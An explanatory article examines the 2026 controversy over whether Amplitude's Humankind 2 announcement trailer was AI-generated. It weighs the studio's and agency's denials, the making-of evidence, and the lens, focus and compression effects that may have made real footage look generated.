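# The dispute over whether the Humankind 2 trailer was AI slop

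## What are Humankind 2, AI video and AI slop?

Humankind 2 is a historical strategy game for PC that the Paris studio Amplitude plans to release in 2027. Amplitude announced it on 25 August 2026 with a short live-action trailer, which many viewers thought was AI-generated and called "AI slop". The studio replied that a crew had filmed it with real actors on practical sets, as GamesRadar+'s *Humankind 2 devs respond to "AI slop" accusations* reported the next day. The dispute blurred the differences between camera footage, computer graphics and AI-generated video. The slang word "slop" added to the confusion because it can mean "bad", "made by a machine", or both.

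### The studio, the game and the show

Romain de Waubert de Genlis and Mathieu Girard, two former employees of the French publisher Ubisoft, founded Amplitude in 2011. They became known for science-fiction strategy games such as *Endless Space* and *Endless Legend*. The Japanese publisher Sega bought the studio in 2016 and sold it in November 2024 to a group of the studio's managers and employees, according to Taylor Wessing (2024), the law firm that advised Sega on the sale. In a note to customers on the Epic Games Store, Amplitude later called its regained independence "crucial" because it could again sell unfinished games and revise them on players' advice. Because it works this way, Amplitude has a lot to lose if it falls out with its players.

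The first *Humankind* came out in August 2021. It is a "4X" game, which stands for explore, expand, exploit and exterminate. The best-known series in the genre is *Civilization*. The player leads a people from nomadic life through six eras, adopting a new historical culture in each, and views the cities and armies on a map from above throughout. The sequel keeps this design. According to its page on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, it will add deeper development of each culture and a changing climate that reshapes the map over time.

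Amplitude chose Gamescom for the announcement. *Gamescom Opening Night Live 2026* (Tach, 2026) describes Gamescom as one of the largest video game fairs in the world and Opening Night Live as its annual kick-off, hosted by the presenter Geoff Keighley and streamed from the Koelnmesse exhibition centre in Cologne. According to Stewart (2026), in *Every Notable Announcement At Gamescom Opening Night Live 2026*, the 2026 show was two hours of trailers and new games. Each game has a minute or two to make an impression.

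An announcement trailer of this kind need not show the game. At the 2025 show, the makers of *Lords of the Fallen II* introduced their game with a short animated film, which PlayStation Blog's *Lords of the Fallen II unveiled, releases 2026 on PS5* called a "cinematic CGI trailer". Amplitude had done something similar before. Twinfinite's *Humankind Launch Trailer Celebrates Release With a Brawl on The Moon* described the first game's launch trailer as a mass brawl on the Moon with only a few glimpses of play. The *HUMANKIND II* entry in the advertising archive Ads of the World says the sequel's trailer shows nine births, from the Neolithic to a spacecraft in the near future, each through the eyes of the newborn child. Players won't see the game from that viewpoint, so a verdict on the trailer, either way, is poor evidence about how Amplitude makes the art in the game itself.

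### Filming, compositing, CGI and generative video

A camera records light from the people and objects in front of it, so every filmed frame shows a physical scene. For this trailer, the crew worked at Nu Boyana Film Studios in Sofia with actors, costumes, built sets and live animals, including chickens, horses and a snake, according to *Real Human Craftsmanship* (Allen, 2026), a summary of the studio's own making-of material.

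Compositing joins separate images into one. Usually, an actor performs in front of an evenly lit green or blue screen. Software then makes that colour transparent, and an artist puts another picture behind the actor and adjusts light, colour and sharpness until the two seem to belong to the same place. Every part of the resulting scene may have been filmed, even though the actor was never in the place it shows.

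CGI, or computer-generated imagery, is made without a camera but takes a lot of human work. Artists build a three-dimensional model of, say, a tornado, and decide how it moves and where the light falls. Software then calculates ("renders") how it would look from a chosen viewpoint. Allen lists the trailer's CGI elements as the weather, a tornado, a nuclear blast and the scenes in space.

Generative AI video is video made by a model trained on existing footage, usually from a text prompt or a still picture. Such models include Google's Veo 3, the Chinese model Kling, and OpenAI's Sora 2, which has since been withdrawn. The user describes a result and the model supplies all the visible detail.

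Most video models with published designs use diffusion, which generates video by removing noise. In training, engineers feed the model many clips with written descriptions. Software compresses each clip into a grid of numbers covering the height, width and duration of the shot, then adds random noise. The model estimates the noise, using the description as a clue, and the training program adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. Once the model is trained, a user can type a prompt such as "a Viking ship in a storm, seen from the deck", which a language model turns into numbers. The software fills a new grid with pure noise, and the model estimates and removes some of it in each of several passes, guided by the prompt, until the grid holds a plausible clip in compressed form. Because the grid spans the whole shot, the model works on all the frames together, which helps keep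 a face or a sail consistent over time. A decoder then expands the grid into ordinary video. If the user also supplies a still picture, the model treats it as a fixed frame and fills in the motion. The process uses no lens, set or three-dimensional ship, so focus, shadows and fingers come out right only to the extent that the model has learned the patterns in its training footage.

A single shot can combine live action, CGI, compositing and generative AI. A filmed mother might stand in front of a CGI sea, with a compositor joining the two and a generative model touching up the sky. A trailer with real actors may therefore still use generative AI, and a computer-generated background may have been made without it. In August, TweakTown said that the footage was not AI-generated, but added that Amplitude had not yet clarified whether it used generative AI in post-production, the stage where editors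 and effects artists finish the filmed material. Gizmodo's *The Fight Over Whether the ‘Humankind 2’ Trailer Is Slop* pointed out that much of the trailer had to be computer-generated, but that this did not prove the use of generative AI, since film-makers were shooting nearly whole films in front of green screens long before it existed.

### What "AI slop" means

"Slop" is an old word for mud, waste and animal feed. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) traced its online use to the anonymous forum 4chan, where from about 2010 users applied it to films and other culture, made without AI, that they found lazy and interchangeable. Users began applying it to AI pictures after the first popular image generators appeared in 2022.

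The term "slop" reached the wider public in 2024. In May, the British programmer Simon Willison took up another user's remark that "slop" was becoming for AI content what "spam" had become for email. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) defined slop as material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", and added that "not all AI-generated content is slop". A month later the *New York Times* explained the term, giving as one example Google's advice to put non-toxic glue on pizza so that the cheese would stick. Bach (2024), in *Slop*, copied the passage to a mailing list for students of American English.

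Dictionaries later defined "slop" in slightly different ways. The Cambridge Dictionary's entry of June 2025 covers very low-quality internet content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence", so a bad video made by people could still qualify. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025 and included AI in its definition, which Fortune (2025) reported as low-quality digital content that is "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". Good work from an AI model would not be slop under either definition.

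Many people do, however, use "slop" to mean that a generative model made some of a work. The day after Opening Night Live, the gaming site Kotaku published *Here Are The Opening Night Live Games You Can Ignore* (Parrish, 2026), whose full headline gave "GenAI Slop" as the reason for ignoring them. Several of the games were listed because their makers had filled in the AI disclosure that Steam requires, a notice on a game's store page that generative AI was used. The article did not argue that these games looked bad, and it described generative AI as a shadow over "some promising games".

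"AI slop" asserts both that something was made with AI and that it is bad, and either can be true without the other. Willison (2025) quoted a critic of a space game in which the same laboratory and the same robot factory turned up on planet after planet. The critic called the result "cold, heartless, procedurally generated slop". Procedural generation means that software assembles a world from ready-made parts under rules that programmers wrote, a technique decades older than generative AI. If the description is accurate, the planets were dull, but not because of generative AI. Li and Banks collected a Reddit comment in which a user praised an AI-generated clip of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop". That phrase would be a contradiction if "slop" only meant "bad".

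*Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) notes that in writing, too, readers can see a text as slop when no AI produced it, and that not all AI text reads as slop.

It is hard to say how common each meaning is. Li and Banks sorted 516 posts and comments that contained the term, from six Reddit forums, dated between January 2023 and October 2025. They counted 108 complaints about visible faults, such as fused limbs and distorted faces, and 35 rejections of something simply because a machine made it. But several of the forums exist to collect AI failures, and none is devoted to games, so the ratio among players could well be different.

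*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) describes slop as having "so far resisted formal definition" and instead offers three typical features. Slop typically has a polished surface with little substance beneath (superficial competence), takes far less work than it would have taken without AI (asymmetric effort), and can be produced in bulk for a mass audience. Viewers can judge polish and substance by looking, but they have to infer effort. The Humankind 2 trailer is an awkward case for that inference because Ads of the World credits it with nearly a hundred extras, nine sets, seven days of preparation and three days of shooting.

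The two meanings require different evidence. Anyone who has watched the trailer can judge whether it is good, and could be right to call it ugly however it was made. Whether a model made it depends on what happened in a studio in Sofia, which a viewer's dislike of the trailer can't establish.

### Why players object to generative AI

Origin would matter less if players did not mind generative AI as such. Many do, and for reasons that go beyond looks.

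Jobs come up constantly in this debate. Keighley told the Gamescom audience that hardly a week passes without headlines about layoffs and studio closures, but he did not blame AI for them. Parrish called AI a contributing factor without estimating how large, and the games business had other troubles in these years. Still, people have some reason to fear for jobs when a publisher as big as South Korea's Krafton announces that it will be an "AI-first" company.

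Some players also object to how generative models are trained. The models learn from existing pictures, writing and footage, often without the creators' permission. These players regard this as theft, so they object to the models' images regardless of quality.

The data centres that run AI models also compete with makers of PCs and consoles for memory and storage chips. Keighley said on stage that the shortage had made gaming hardware more expensive than ever, which affects even players who have never seen a generated image in a game. Parrish thought it inconsistent of him to complain about prices and then promote games from companies that are investing heavily in AI.

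Poor quality remains the most immediate complaint. Kotaku reported the reaction to another game's trailer, whose maker admitted after the backlash that it contained AI-generated art. One viewer called it "nauseatingly bad" and also complained about what AI was doing to gaming hardware. Better models would improve the quality but wouldn't resolve objections about hardware, jobs or training, so a player who holds those objections has reason to ask how a studio made its trailer even when it looks superb.

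## Was the Humankind 2 trailer made with AI?

There is strong evidence that a crew filmed the trailer's actors on built sets in Sofia. It is harder to establish whether anyone used a generative model on the effects that artists added afterwards. Amplitude and its advertising agency both deny it, but Amplitude's first public answer was ambiguous, which left viewers and journalists unsure for about a week.

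### Nine births

The trailer shows nine births from the newborn's point of view, with people leaning in close to the lens. BETC, the Paris agency that conceived and directed the film, listed the settings in a campaign text for the advertising press, available on Ads of the World: the prehistoric world, ancient Egypt, the Maya civilisation, a Viking longship in a storm, feudal China, London during the Black Death, a pioneers' wagon in the American West, France in the Second World War and a spacecraft orbiting the Earth. The mother in the spacecraft is the heroine of the first game. Muse by Clios' *BETC Paris Stages 9 Births From Different Eras to Hype 'Humankind 2'*, an interview with the film's two directors, includes the remark that no advertisement can ever have shown so many umbilical cords being cut.

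Most of the children in the trailer arrive at a bad moment. Berlik (2026), in *Humankind 2 rozczarowuje AI?*, a report for the Polish site gram.pl, noted a screaming Viking and a family of American settlers, with a tornado, riders and a nuclear explosion in the background. Creative Bloq's *The Humankind 2 trailer looks so much like AI* describes a fisheye-style lens that bends the edges of the frame and stretches faces and rooms.

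Reports disagree about the film's length. Benjamin Le Breton, one of the two directors, put it at 73 seconds in a statement that Amplitude sent to the press in September, and Allen repeated the figure. BETC's campaign text gives 95 seconds, as does Muse by Clios. Gizmodo called it a 90-second video, presumably rounding. Both exact figures come from BETC, so the discrepancy is unlikely to be an outsider's mistake. Agencies often cut an advertisement to several lengths, and there may be a 73-second version with the same nine births. Or Le Breton may have timed only the births, without the titles. Nobody involved has explained the difference, and it has no bearing on whether BETC used AI.

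### The accusations and the first reply

Amplitude showed the trailer on the evening of 25 August (26 August in Japan, the date Japanese reports give). Viewers began calling it AI slop almost immediately. Some thought a model had generated the whole trailer, and others thought it had generated only parts. Proof that actors stood on a set would refute the first claim but not the second.

The studio answered on X the same day. It said the live-action trailer was shot at Nu Boyana Film Studios in Sofia with "real actors, practical sets, and custom-made props created specifically for the production", and promised to publish images from the shoot soon.

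Amplitude's answer was specific and would have been risky if false, because the studio named a place where dozens of people would have seen the work, any of whom could have contradicted it. But the answer covered only what was in front of the camera. Amplitude did not mention AI, the sea around the longship, the tornado or the view from orbit. The post would still have been accurate if the trailer had combined real actors with AI-generated backgrounds.

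GamesRadar+ quoted one person who replied that they hoped the statement was true because the premise was good, and described another who posted stills from the trailer and asked whether anyone could really have made them without generative AI. According to Creative Bloq, some viewers were sure they had found faults typical of AI models, while others thought the footage looked like deliberately stylised camerawork.

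A user called "centrist fan", who had already seen AI slop in which historical figures take selfies, blamed the studio, writing "You did kind of set yourself up there". Goldman (2026), in *Twórcy Humankind 2 posądzani o użycie AI w trailerze z Gamescomu*, made a milder version of the point for the Polish magazine CD-Action, writing that a film can apparently take inspiration from a trend that began with AI without using any. This complaint is about the choice of idea, so a person can make it and still fully believe the studio's account.

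Journalists quoted a few of these replies and did not count the rest. Nobody knows what share of viewers suspected AI or how many changed their minds after the studio's post.

### What the press knew in August

By early afternoon on 26 August, the magazine PC Gamer had received photographs from the set. Citing its report, Berlik wrote that they showed actors, parts of physical sets and the blue background the crew used for compositing. The photographs were the first material evidence to reach anyone outside the production, though they came from the studio.

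The photographs supported the studio on the main point. They also confirmed that the crew had planned to add backgrounds, so they could not settle whether the effects were made with AI. Berlik correctly wrote that Amplitude had not explained how it made everything it added in post-production, and had not said outright that it used no generative AI at any stage.

Other reporters were less careful. Creative Bloq stated that the trailer "isn't made using AI", which was more than Amplitude had claimed. In TweakTown's *Developers of Humankind II respond to accusations of AI-generated Gamescom 2026 trailer*, Connor (2026) called accusations of this kind baseless, but also noted that the studio had not clarified what happened in post-production. Those two statements are hard to reconcile. By then, the accusation that the footage was wholly generated did look baseless, but the accusation about the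 effects was only unproven.

GamesRadar+ was inclined to believe the developers, partly because the game's Steam page carried no AI disclosure. The missing disclosure adds little support to the developers' account, because they fill it in themselves.

Gizmodo followed with an article on 27 August, noting that Amplitude had not "come out and said that no AI was used". The writer thought the trailer might or might not contain some generative AI, which was a fair reading of the evidence public at the time.

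### The denial and the making-of film

The first explicit denial seems to have come from the agency, BETC. In its campaign text, BETC acknowledges digital effects and CGI, "but no generative artificial intelligence". The Stable, an Australian advertising site, had the text online by 3 September. Few players read the advertising press, and the denial drew much less notice than what Amplitude did next.

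On 4 September, Amplitude released a making-of film. According to the video details published with *HUMANKIND 2 dévoile les coulisses de son trailer d’annonce* (Schmurz, 2026), it runs for 97 seconds, which is about as long as the trailer. The fullest account of the studio's position that day is *The AI Panic Is Forcing Developers To Prove Their Trailers Were Made By Humans* (Zwiezen, 2026), published by Kotaku. Zwiezen reported that the film begins by explaining that online comments about AI slop had prompted it. He paraphrased Amplitude as saying that it had used no AI tools to generate any part of the trailer, and that the trailer combined real people, animals and sets with computer graphics.

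The press release that accompanied the film did not include the denial. *Amplitude Studios revela os bastidores do trailer de anúncio de HUMANKIND 2* (Fernandes, 2026), a Brazilian article that followed the release closely, presented the film as the studio's response to "great interest" from the community. It emphasized real actors, craftsmanship and visual effects without mentioning AI. Some outlets added the missing context. *Il trailer di Humankind 2 accusato di essere fatto con l'IA* (Tagliaferri, 2026) told Italian readers that the film was also a response to accusations of using generative AI.

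An interviewer for Muse by Clios asked Le Breton and his co-director, Arnaud Assouline, why they had not used AI. They accepted the premise and said that a film about birth and bodies needed to feel organic, and that they wanted real water, fire and faces around the camera. For accuracy, they also wanted to research costumes and props with the same care as Amplitude, which employs a full-time historian. They found it funny that some viewers had demanded a making-of as proof, and ironic that the period detail might have made people suspicious.

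They also volunteered that the film contains visual effects and post-production work, and said "everything we started with was real". That phrase describes the raw material, so on its own, like the studio's post of 25 August, it would leave open whether generative AI was used later. But the magazine's introduction says the team avoided generative AI altogether, which matches BETC's campaign text.

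Allen's summary appeared on 7 September. Rezende (2026), in *HUMANKIND 2*, went over the making-of film again for a Brazilian site on 14 September, and coverage seems to have stopped after that. By early December 2026, it appeared that no crew member had publicly contradicted the studio and that no one had published a technical analysis that found generated images in the trailer. The studio had not changed its account.

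### The shoot in numbers

The most detailed figures come from RIKUSYO (2026), *生成AI疑惑がかけられた『HUMANKIND 2』発表トレイラーのメイキング映像が公開！*, a 5 September report for the Japanese site Game\*Spark. It covers the release of a making-of film for the trailer, which the headline describes as "suspected of generative AI". Most of the figures can be compared with BETC's own.

| | RIKUSYO | BETC's text on Ads of the World |
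|---|---|---|
| Actors | 25 | no figure |
| Extras | more than 100 | nearly 100 |
| Crew | about 150 | no figure |
| Preparation | 7 days | 7 days |
| Shooting | 3 days | 3 days |
| Effects company | LiveFX | Light VFX |

RIKUSYO adds pigs and several dozen rats or mice (the Japanese word covers both) to Allen's list of animals, and says there were five chickens.

The two accounts agree on the schedule and nearly agree on the number of extras, which one side probably rounded up and the other down. The figures for actors and crew come only from RIKUSYO's report. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because the accounts come from Amplitude, which paid for the film, and BETC, which made it.

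Amplitude called the effects company "LiveFX" in its press release, and reports based on the release copied that name. BETC's credits list the company as "Light VFX" and name five people there, including the effects supervisor, Etienne Salançon, and the head of CG, Raphaël Bot-Gartner. The credits are probably right, because a credit list with names and job titles is usually prepared more carefully than a press release.

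Nine eras in three days is an average of three a day, which sounds fast, but the directors' account makes it more plausible. They told Muse by Clios that while writing the script they were already looking at available sets and working out what each could become, so the crew may not have built every set from scratch. This is consistent with the studio's post, which most naturally reads as saying that the props were custom-made and the sets were physical, without saying that the sets were custom-made too.

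Shooting began with the Second World War scenes. Le Breton and Assouline, who normally write advertisements for others to direct, had never directed before. They recalled actors performing inches from the lens while others fired rifles behind them, and then the first explosion. Their account is specific, and many other people who were there could say if it was false, though an anecdote alone proves little.

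BETC had also made films of this kind before. shots' *Lunar fight path* credits the agency, the director Edouard Salier and the Paris effects house Digital District with the Moon brawl film that launched the first game. shots' *Hail Lucy Adams, first of SEGA’s name* describes another BETC trailer for the game, which follows one woman from the Neanderthals to the invention of rock and roll. Its director, Romain Chassaing, was experienced in effects-heavy advertisements. The first game came out in 2021, before image generators became popular, so the agency clearly knew how to put actors into impossible places without such tools. This doesn't show which tools its contractors chose in 2026.

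### How far the evidence goes

The idea that a model generated the entire trailer is no longer credible. PC Gamer had photographs of the actors and sets within a day of the premiere, too soon for Amplitude to have staged a shoot in response to the accusations. The making-of film then showed the people, animals and sets in motion, and BETC's credits name about 35 people, including a director of photography, a costume designer, a hair stylist and a make-up artist. Faking the making-of film with a video model is possible in principle, but it would be harder than paying for a real shoot, because everyone credited would have to lend their names to work they had not done, and a studio in Sofia would have to lend its name to a shoot it had never hosted.

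The same evidence supports the narrower claim that the performances in the trailer are real. Anyone can compare the costumes, rooms and faces in the making-of film with those in the finished shots. Zwiezen, who says he hates AI-generated content, accepted that real people had made the trailer.

The making-of footage can't show whether AI was used in post-production, because it was shot on set before that work began. It can show a woman in front of a blue screen, but not whether the storm that later replaced the blue was filmed, made with CGI or generated by a video model. It also can't show whether someone later used a generative tool to extend a wall, add people to a crowd or retouch a face.

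Footage from Sofia is least informative about the scenes that Amplitude acknowledges as CGI, such as the tornado. Tagliaferri wrote that the making-of film shows the live shoot and explains the use of CGI. That explanation helps, but it is testimony, so its reliability depends on the people who give it.

There are reasons to believe Amplitude and BETC. When Amplitude issued its broader denial, nobody had refuted its narrower statement of 25 August. A studio that knew the trailer contained generated images could have released its footage, repeated that the actors were real, and stopped there. Amplitude instead made a claim that one former contractor could disprove with a screenshot. BETC made the same claim in the advertising press, where effects artists and rival agencies would see it. Both companies had a strong interest in denying the charge, and their denials came after the backlash. But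 the denials are specific and consistent with each other, and nobody appears to have contradicted them in the three months since.

Amplitude commissioned the film and BETC directed it, but a separate effects company added the tornado, which slightly weakens these statements. The published accounts quote Le Breton and Assouline, who would know what they asked for and approved, but not Salançon or his colleagues, who would know which software the artists used.

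The denials also don't cover every possible use of AI. BETC rules out generative AI, and Amplitude, in Zwiezen's paraphrase, rules out AI tools that generated any part of the trailer. Effects artists also use machine-learning tools that generate no new scenery, for instance to cut an actor out of a background or remove grain from a dark shot. Neither company clearly rules these out, though few of the people who called the trailer "slop" would have had them in mind. Both statements are about the finished film, and neither addresses whether anyone used an image generator for early sketches of a set.

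The available evidence suggests that the trailer was filmed and uses conventional digital effects, and the denial that generative AI was used is very probably true. But nobody outside the production has checked it. If a single artist had used a generative tool to fill in one patch of sky, the making-of film would look the same, and Amplitude might not know.

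## Why did filmed footage look generated?

The trailer looks strange mainly because it is shot from a newborn's point of view, with a wide lens very close to people's faces. It also resembles a kind of AI video that was popular on social media the year before. Journalists proposed these and several other explanations within days of the premiere, and the two directors later added another. All of them are guesses. Nobody has changed one feature of the trailer and tested whether fewer viewers suspect AI, so the only way to judge each guess is by how well it fits the optics, the production record and the footage.

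The guesses don't all agree. Gizmodo thought AI video tends to look too crisp and in focus, and compared it to watching *The Hobbit* at 48 frames per second, twice the usual cinema rate, where the picture was technically excellent but somehow felt wrong. Zwiezen instead blamed "a blurriness to the visuals". They may have had different parts of the frame in mind, since Gizmodo also noticed blur at the edges. But if sharpness and blur both count as signs of AI, a viewer who already has doubts can find support for them in almost any footage.

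### A wide lens close to the face

The crew used a wide-angle lens, "often at very close range", according to BETC's text on Ads of the World. Creative Bloq attributed much of the trailer's surreal quality to the bent edges and stretched faces.

Both the lens and its distance from the actor can distort a face. A fisheye lens bends straight lines, more strongly towards the edges of the frame. An ordinary wide-angle lens keeps lines straight but stretches anything near the edge, so a round face in the corner looks oval. Filming from close up enlarges the nearest features relative to the rest. If the tip of an actor's nose is 15 cm from the lens and the ears are 12 cm further back, the nose appears 1.8 times as large, relative to the ears, as it would from far away. At 1.5 metres, it appears only 8 per cent larger. Some of the actors performed inches from the lens, so their faces must have looked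 badly out of proportion.

Lens distortion is one of the most convincing of the proposed causes. Distorted faces are one of the faults people have learned to look for in AI images, and here a lens produced them. In principle a viewer could tell the difference, because a lens makes an actor's nose grow steadily as the actor leans in and shrink as the actor leans back, while a video model's mistakes need not follow any such pattern. But few people would check for this in a shot that lasts a few seconds.

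### The newborn's viewpoint

TweakTown blamed the odd camera angle and everyone staring straight into the lens. Actors in dramas seldom look into the camera, but people often do in selfies and video diaries. Zwiezen's first guess was similar, an "oddly stiff" point-of-view shot.

The footage looks stiff because it is shot from the viewpoint of a newborn, who can't lift its head or turn to follow someone across a room. Le Breton and Assouline told Muse by Clios that they had to work out how high the camera should be, how close the actors should come and what a baby could see. They said they had no earlier film to copy because they had never seen a birth treated this way. Berlik thought the style was meant to be disturbing and listed it, along with the perspective and the effects, as a reason people suspected AI.

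The viewpoint also removes some of the reassurance that cutting between angles gives an audience. When the room and the people match from each angle, the place seems solid. This trailer shows only what the child sees, so it can't cut to a view of the child or look back from the other side of the room. But first-person films are much older than AI. *Lady in the Lake* (1947) shows nearly everything through a detective's eyes. The viewpoint therefore explains why the trailer felt unnatural, but not why viewers thought AI had made it.

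### Fast cuts and crowded frames

Creative Bloq also mentioned the "short, sharp edits". With nine births in 73 to 95 seconds, each gets at most about eight to ten and a half seconds on average. Output Lag's *Humankind II announced by Amplitude Studios for 2027 on Steam* (2026) describes game footage after the live action, so the births may have had less time in the version shown at Gamescom. Google's Veo 3 model made clips of up to eight seconds when it came out in 2025, and people who used such models had to string short clips together. Quick cutting is therefore familiar from AI video, but equally so from trailers in general.

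Unusually, the trailer changes its setting and cast with each birth. Viewers can often recognize a generated video when a face or a room changes between shots, but they can't use that check here because almost everything is supposed to change.

Even people who wrote about the trailer seem to have misread parts of it. Output Lag lists "a woman in a bonnet in a ship's cabin", but BETC's list of settings has no such scene, and the woman is most likely in the pioneers' wagon. Gizmodo joked that the studio in Sofia was unlikely to have a spare Tenochtitlan in a back room, but Tenochtitlan was the Aztec capital, and BETC says the sequence is Maya.

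These slips cast some doubt on the directors' theory that the period detail made people suspicious, an explanation that flatters the people who did the research. If a journalist can mistake Maya for Aztec, the accuracy of the costumes probably made little difference to most viewers. A frame packed with props might still have looked suspicious, because image models also tend to fill every corner with plausible objects, but that would be true however good the research was.

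### Real actors, digital surroundings

Gizmodo's main theory was that real actors looked uncanny because they stood in an environment "that's entirely computer-generated". Composites can look wrong in this way if the light on an actor's face comes from a slightly different direction than the light in the background, or if the background is too sharp for its distance. Viewers often notice that something is off without being able to say what.

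The theory fits the scenes with the most CGI, which Tagliaferri reports the effects company used for whatever was hardest to recreate. In the tornado scene and the view from orbit, an actor shares the frame with things that weren't there during filming.

But "entirely computer-generated" is wrong as a description of the whole trailer. BETC counts "nine eras, as many sets", and Amplitude, quoted by Zwiezen, describes "multiple practical sets, each designed to represent a different era". Some of the spectacle was physical too, including the explosion on the Second World War set. The mistake is understandable because Gizmodo published on 27 August, when the public knew much less about the sets. The article's best evidence for a digital environment was a single shot.

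### The running woman at 0:35

Between 0:35 and 0:40, a woman runs towards the camera as it moves away from her. The shot is from the newborn's point of view, so somebody is presumably carrying the child off. Gizmodo observed that the woman is in focus, or nearly in focus, wherever one pauses the video. If she does blur, she is sharp again within a frame or two. Everything else in the middle of the picture is also sharp, while the edges are blurred. Gizmodo argued that nobody would find this odd in a video game, but that it would be extremely difficult to film in a real marketplace full of extras, because keeping near and far objects sharp takes a great deal of light and is even harder with a moving camera.

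That is good advice for many lenses, but it doesn't hold for very wide ones. A lens focuses perfectly at only one distance. A point nearer or farther away makes a small disc on the camera's sensor instead of a dot, and as long as the disc is small enough, viewers still see it as sharp. The range of distances over which this holds is the depth of field. Photographers work it out from the hyperfocal distance, H, which is the closest distance at which they can focus a lens and still have everything out to the horizon look sharp:

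H = f²/(Nc) + f

Here f is the focal length, which is short for wide lenses and long for telephoto ones. N is the f-number, which is lower when the lens opens wider. The largest disc that still looks like a dot has diameter c, and 0.025 mm is a reasonable value for a cinema camera. When the lens is focused at H, the sharp zone begins at H/2.

For a 12 mm lens at N = 4, the square of the focal length is 144 and N times c is 0.1, so H is 1,440 mm plus 12 mm, or about 1.45 metres. Everything from about 0.73 metres to the horizon is sharp. For a 50 mm lens at the same setting, H is about 25 metres, because the formula squares the focal length. The table gives the sharp zone for three lenses, all at N = 4.

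| Focal length | Focused at | Sharp from | Sharp to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mm | 1.45 m | 0.73 m | infinity |
| 12 mm | 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0.38 m |
| 24 mm | 1.45 m | 1.16 m | 1.93 m |
| 50 mm | 1.45 m | 1.37 m | 1.54 m |
| 50 mm | 25 m | 12.5 m | infinity |

Gizmodo's account is right for the 50 mm lens. With the woman 1.45 metres away, the camera assistant would have to keep her inside a zone about 16 cm deep while both she and the camera were moving. To give that lens the same depth as the 12 mm one, the crew would have to close it down to about N = 71, far beyond the range of ordinary cinema lenses, and use roughly 300 times as much light. With the 12 mm lens, they could leave the focus fixed. They could even work in half the light by opening the lens to N = 2.8 and focusing at about two metres, which would keep everything sharp from about one metre to the horizon.

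Nobody has said which lens the crew used. In its text, BETC calls the lens wide-angle and credits Anna Smoronova as director of photography, but gives no focal length, so 12 mm is only an illustration. The brief slips that Gizmodo noticed could mean the lens was somewhat longer or the woman came very close. With a 24 mm lens focused at 1.45 metres, she would go out of focus if she came about 30 cm nearer, but the far end of the street would also be soft, and Gizmodo didn't see that. A sudden jolt of the camera could also blur her for a frame. Small accidents like these are common on a real shoot, while a games programmer or CGI artist would have to add them on purpose.

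Motion blur is an ordinary explanation for the blurred edges too. It appears when something moves across the picture while the camera is exposing a frame, however well focused the camera is, though Gizmodo treated it as a kind of lost focus. As a camera moves straight backwards, the scene shrinks towards the centre of the picture, so points near the edge travel furthest. If the camera retreats at three metres a second and exposes each frame for 1/48 of a second, the usual setting in cinema, it moves about 6 cm per exposure. An object three metres away then shifts by about 2 per cent of its distance from the centre. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, that is about 20 pixels at the left or right edge and almost nothing in the middle. The woman keeps pace with the camera, so apart from her arms and legs she hardly moves in the frame.

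A wide lens on a retreating camera should therefore record roughly this pattern of a sharp centre and streaked edges. Wide lenses also tend to be softer towards the edges. Zwiezen wrote, without giving his source, that the blur was "added in post-production". He may be right, since editors often strengthen an effect that is already there. None of these causes requires a generative model, or even CGI.

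No published account identifies the marketplace shot or states that its street was a set. Gizmodo did not name the period. The best match in Output Lag's list of scenes is "a crowded timber-framed street", which sounds like BETC's plague-era London. Feudal China is also possible, because if the nine births were equally long and ran for 73 seconds in the order BETC gives, the 35th second would fall in the Chinese sequence, just before London. In either case, the woman probably ran past something solid, since BETC says there was a set for every era. But the crew also worked with blue screens, and artists may have extended the street behind her. The sharpness of the background doesn't show whether they did, because a real street filmed with a wide lens would look as sharp as a digital one.

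The same calculation shows that even the 12 mm lens, focused on an actor's face 30 cm away, should be sharp only from 25 to about 38 cm, leaving the room behind soft. If faces and distant backgrounds are equally sharp in the trailer's close-ups, the most likely reason is compositing, because the crew could have filmed the actor and the background separately. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of face and background sharpness in those shots.

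### Compression and small screens

Gizmodo also mentioned, in passing, the "havoc" that compression on Steam and YouTube can wreak on a video. The article offered no evidence that this had happened to the trailer. To save data, a streaming service stores much of each frame as changes from the frames around it and discards fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. Skin texture, film grain and strands of hair are among the first details lost, which can leave faces smooth and waxy, as in some generated video. Rain, smoke, crowds and sudden cuts are the hardest material to compress, and the trailer has plenty of all of these.

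A comparison of BETC's master copy with the streamed version would show how much detail compression removed, but nobody has published one. Compression affects every trailer that players watch online, so it can't explain why they singled out this one, though it may have made an already odd picture look slightly odder.

Zwiezen guessed that many people saw the trailer on a phone, where details are harder to make out, though nobody knows how many did. A phone held upright shows a widescreen film in a strip about seven centimetres across. At that size, slightly soft areas look sharp, which exaggerates the deep focus that bothered Gizmodo. Viewers also can't see the stitching on a costume or the grain of a wooden beam. But the flaws of generated video are just as hard to see on a small screen, so phone viewers should also have missed some of the things that make people suspicious.

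Some viewers looked more closely, including one in GamesRadar+'s report who posted stills, but stills from this trailer are a poor test of whether it was generated. A paused frame can catch a face mid-expression, stretched by the lens and blurred by movement. It also removes the motion that would have shown that the stretching was consistent.

### A format that AI had made familiar

The remaining cause was the trailer's premise rather than its visuals. The viewer opens their eyes in one historical period after another, and many people had already seen AI do something similar.

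The genre began with still pictures. In March 2023, the artist Jyo John Mulloor posted AI-generated "selfies" of historical figures, including Mahatma Gandhi. By early 2025, first-person videos were drawing millions of views on TikTok. A typical one invited the viewer to "wake up" in Pompeii on the day of the eruption or in a town struck by the Black Death. In May 2025, Google released Veo 3, which could generate speech along with the picture, and users then made video diaries in which biblical characters chatted to a camera they appeared to be holding.

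BETC's film has much in common with these clips. According to its own description, the child in each sequence "opens its eyes onto a whole new world". That is close to the premise of the TikTok videos, and one of the film's settings is plague-era London. The viewer who told the studio it had set itself up had noticed the resemblance.

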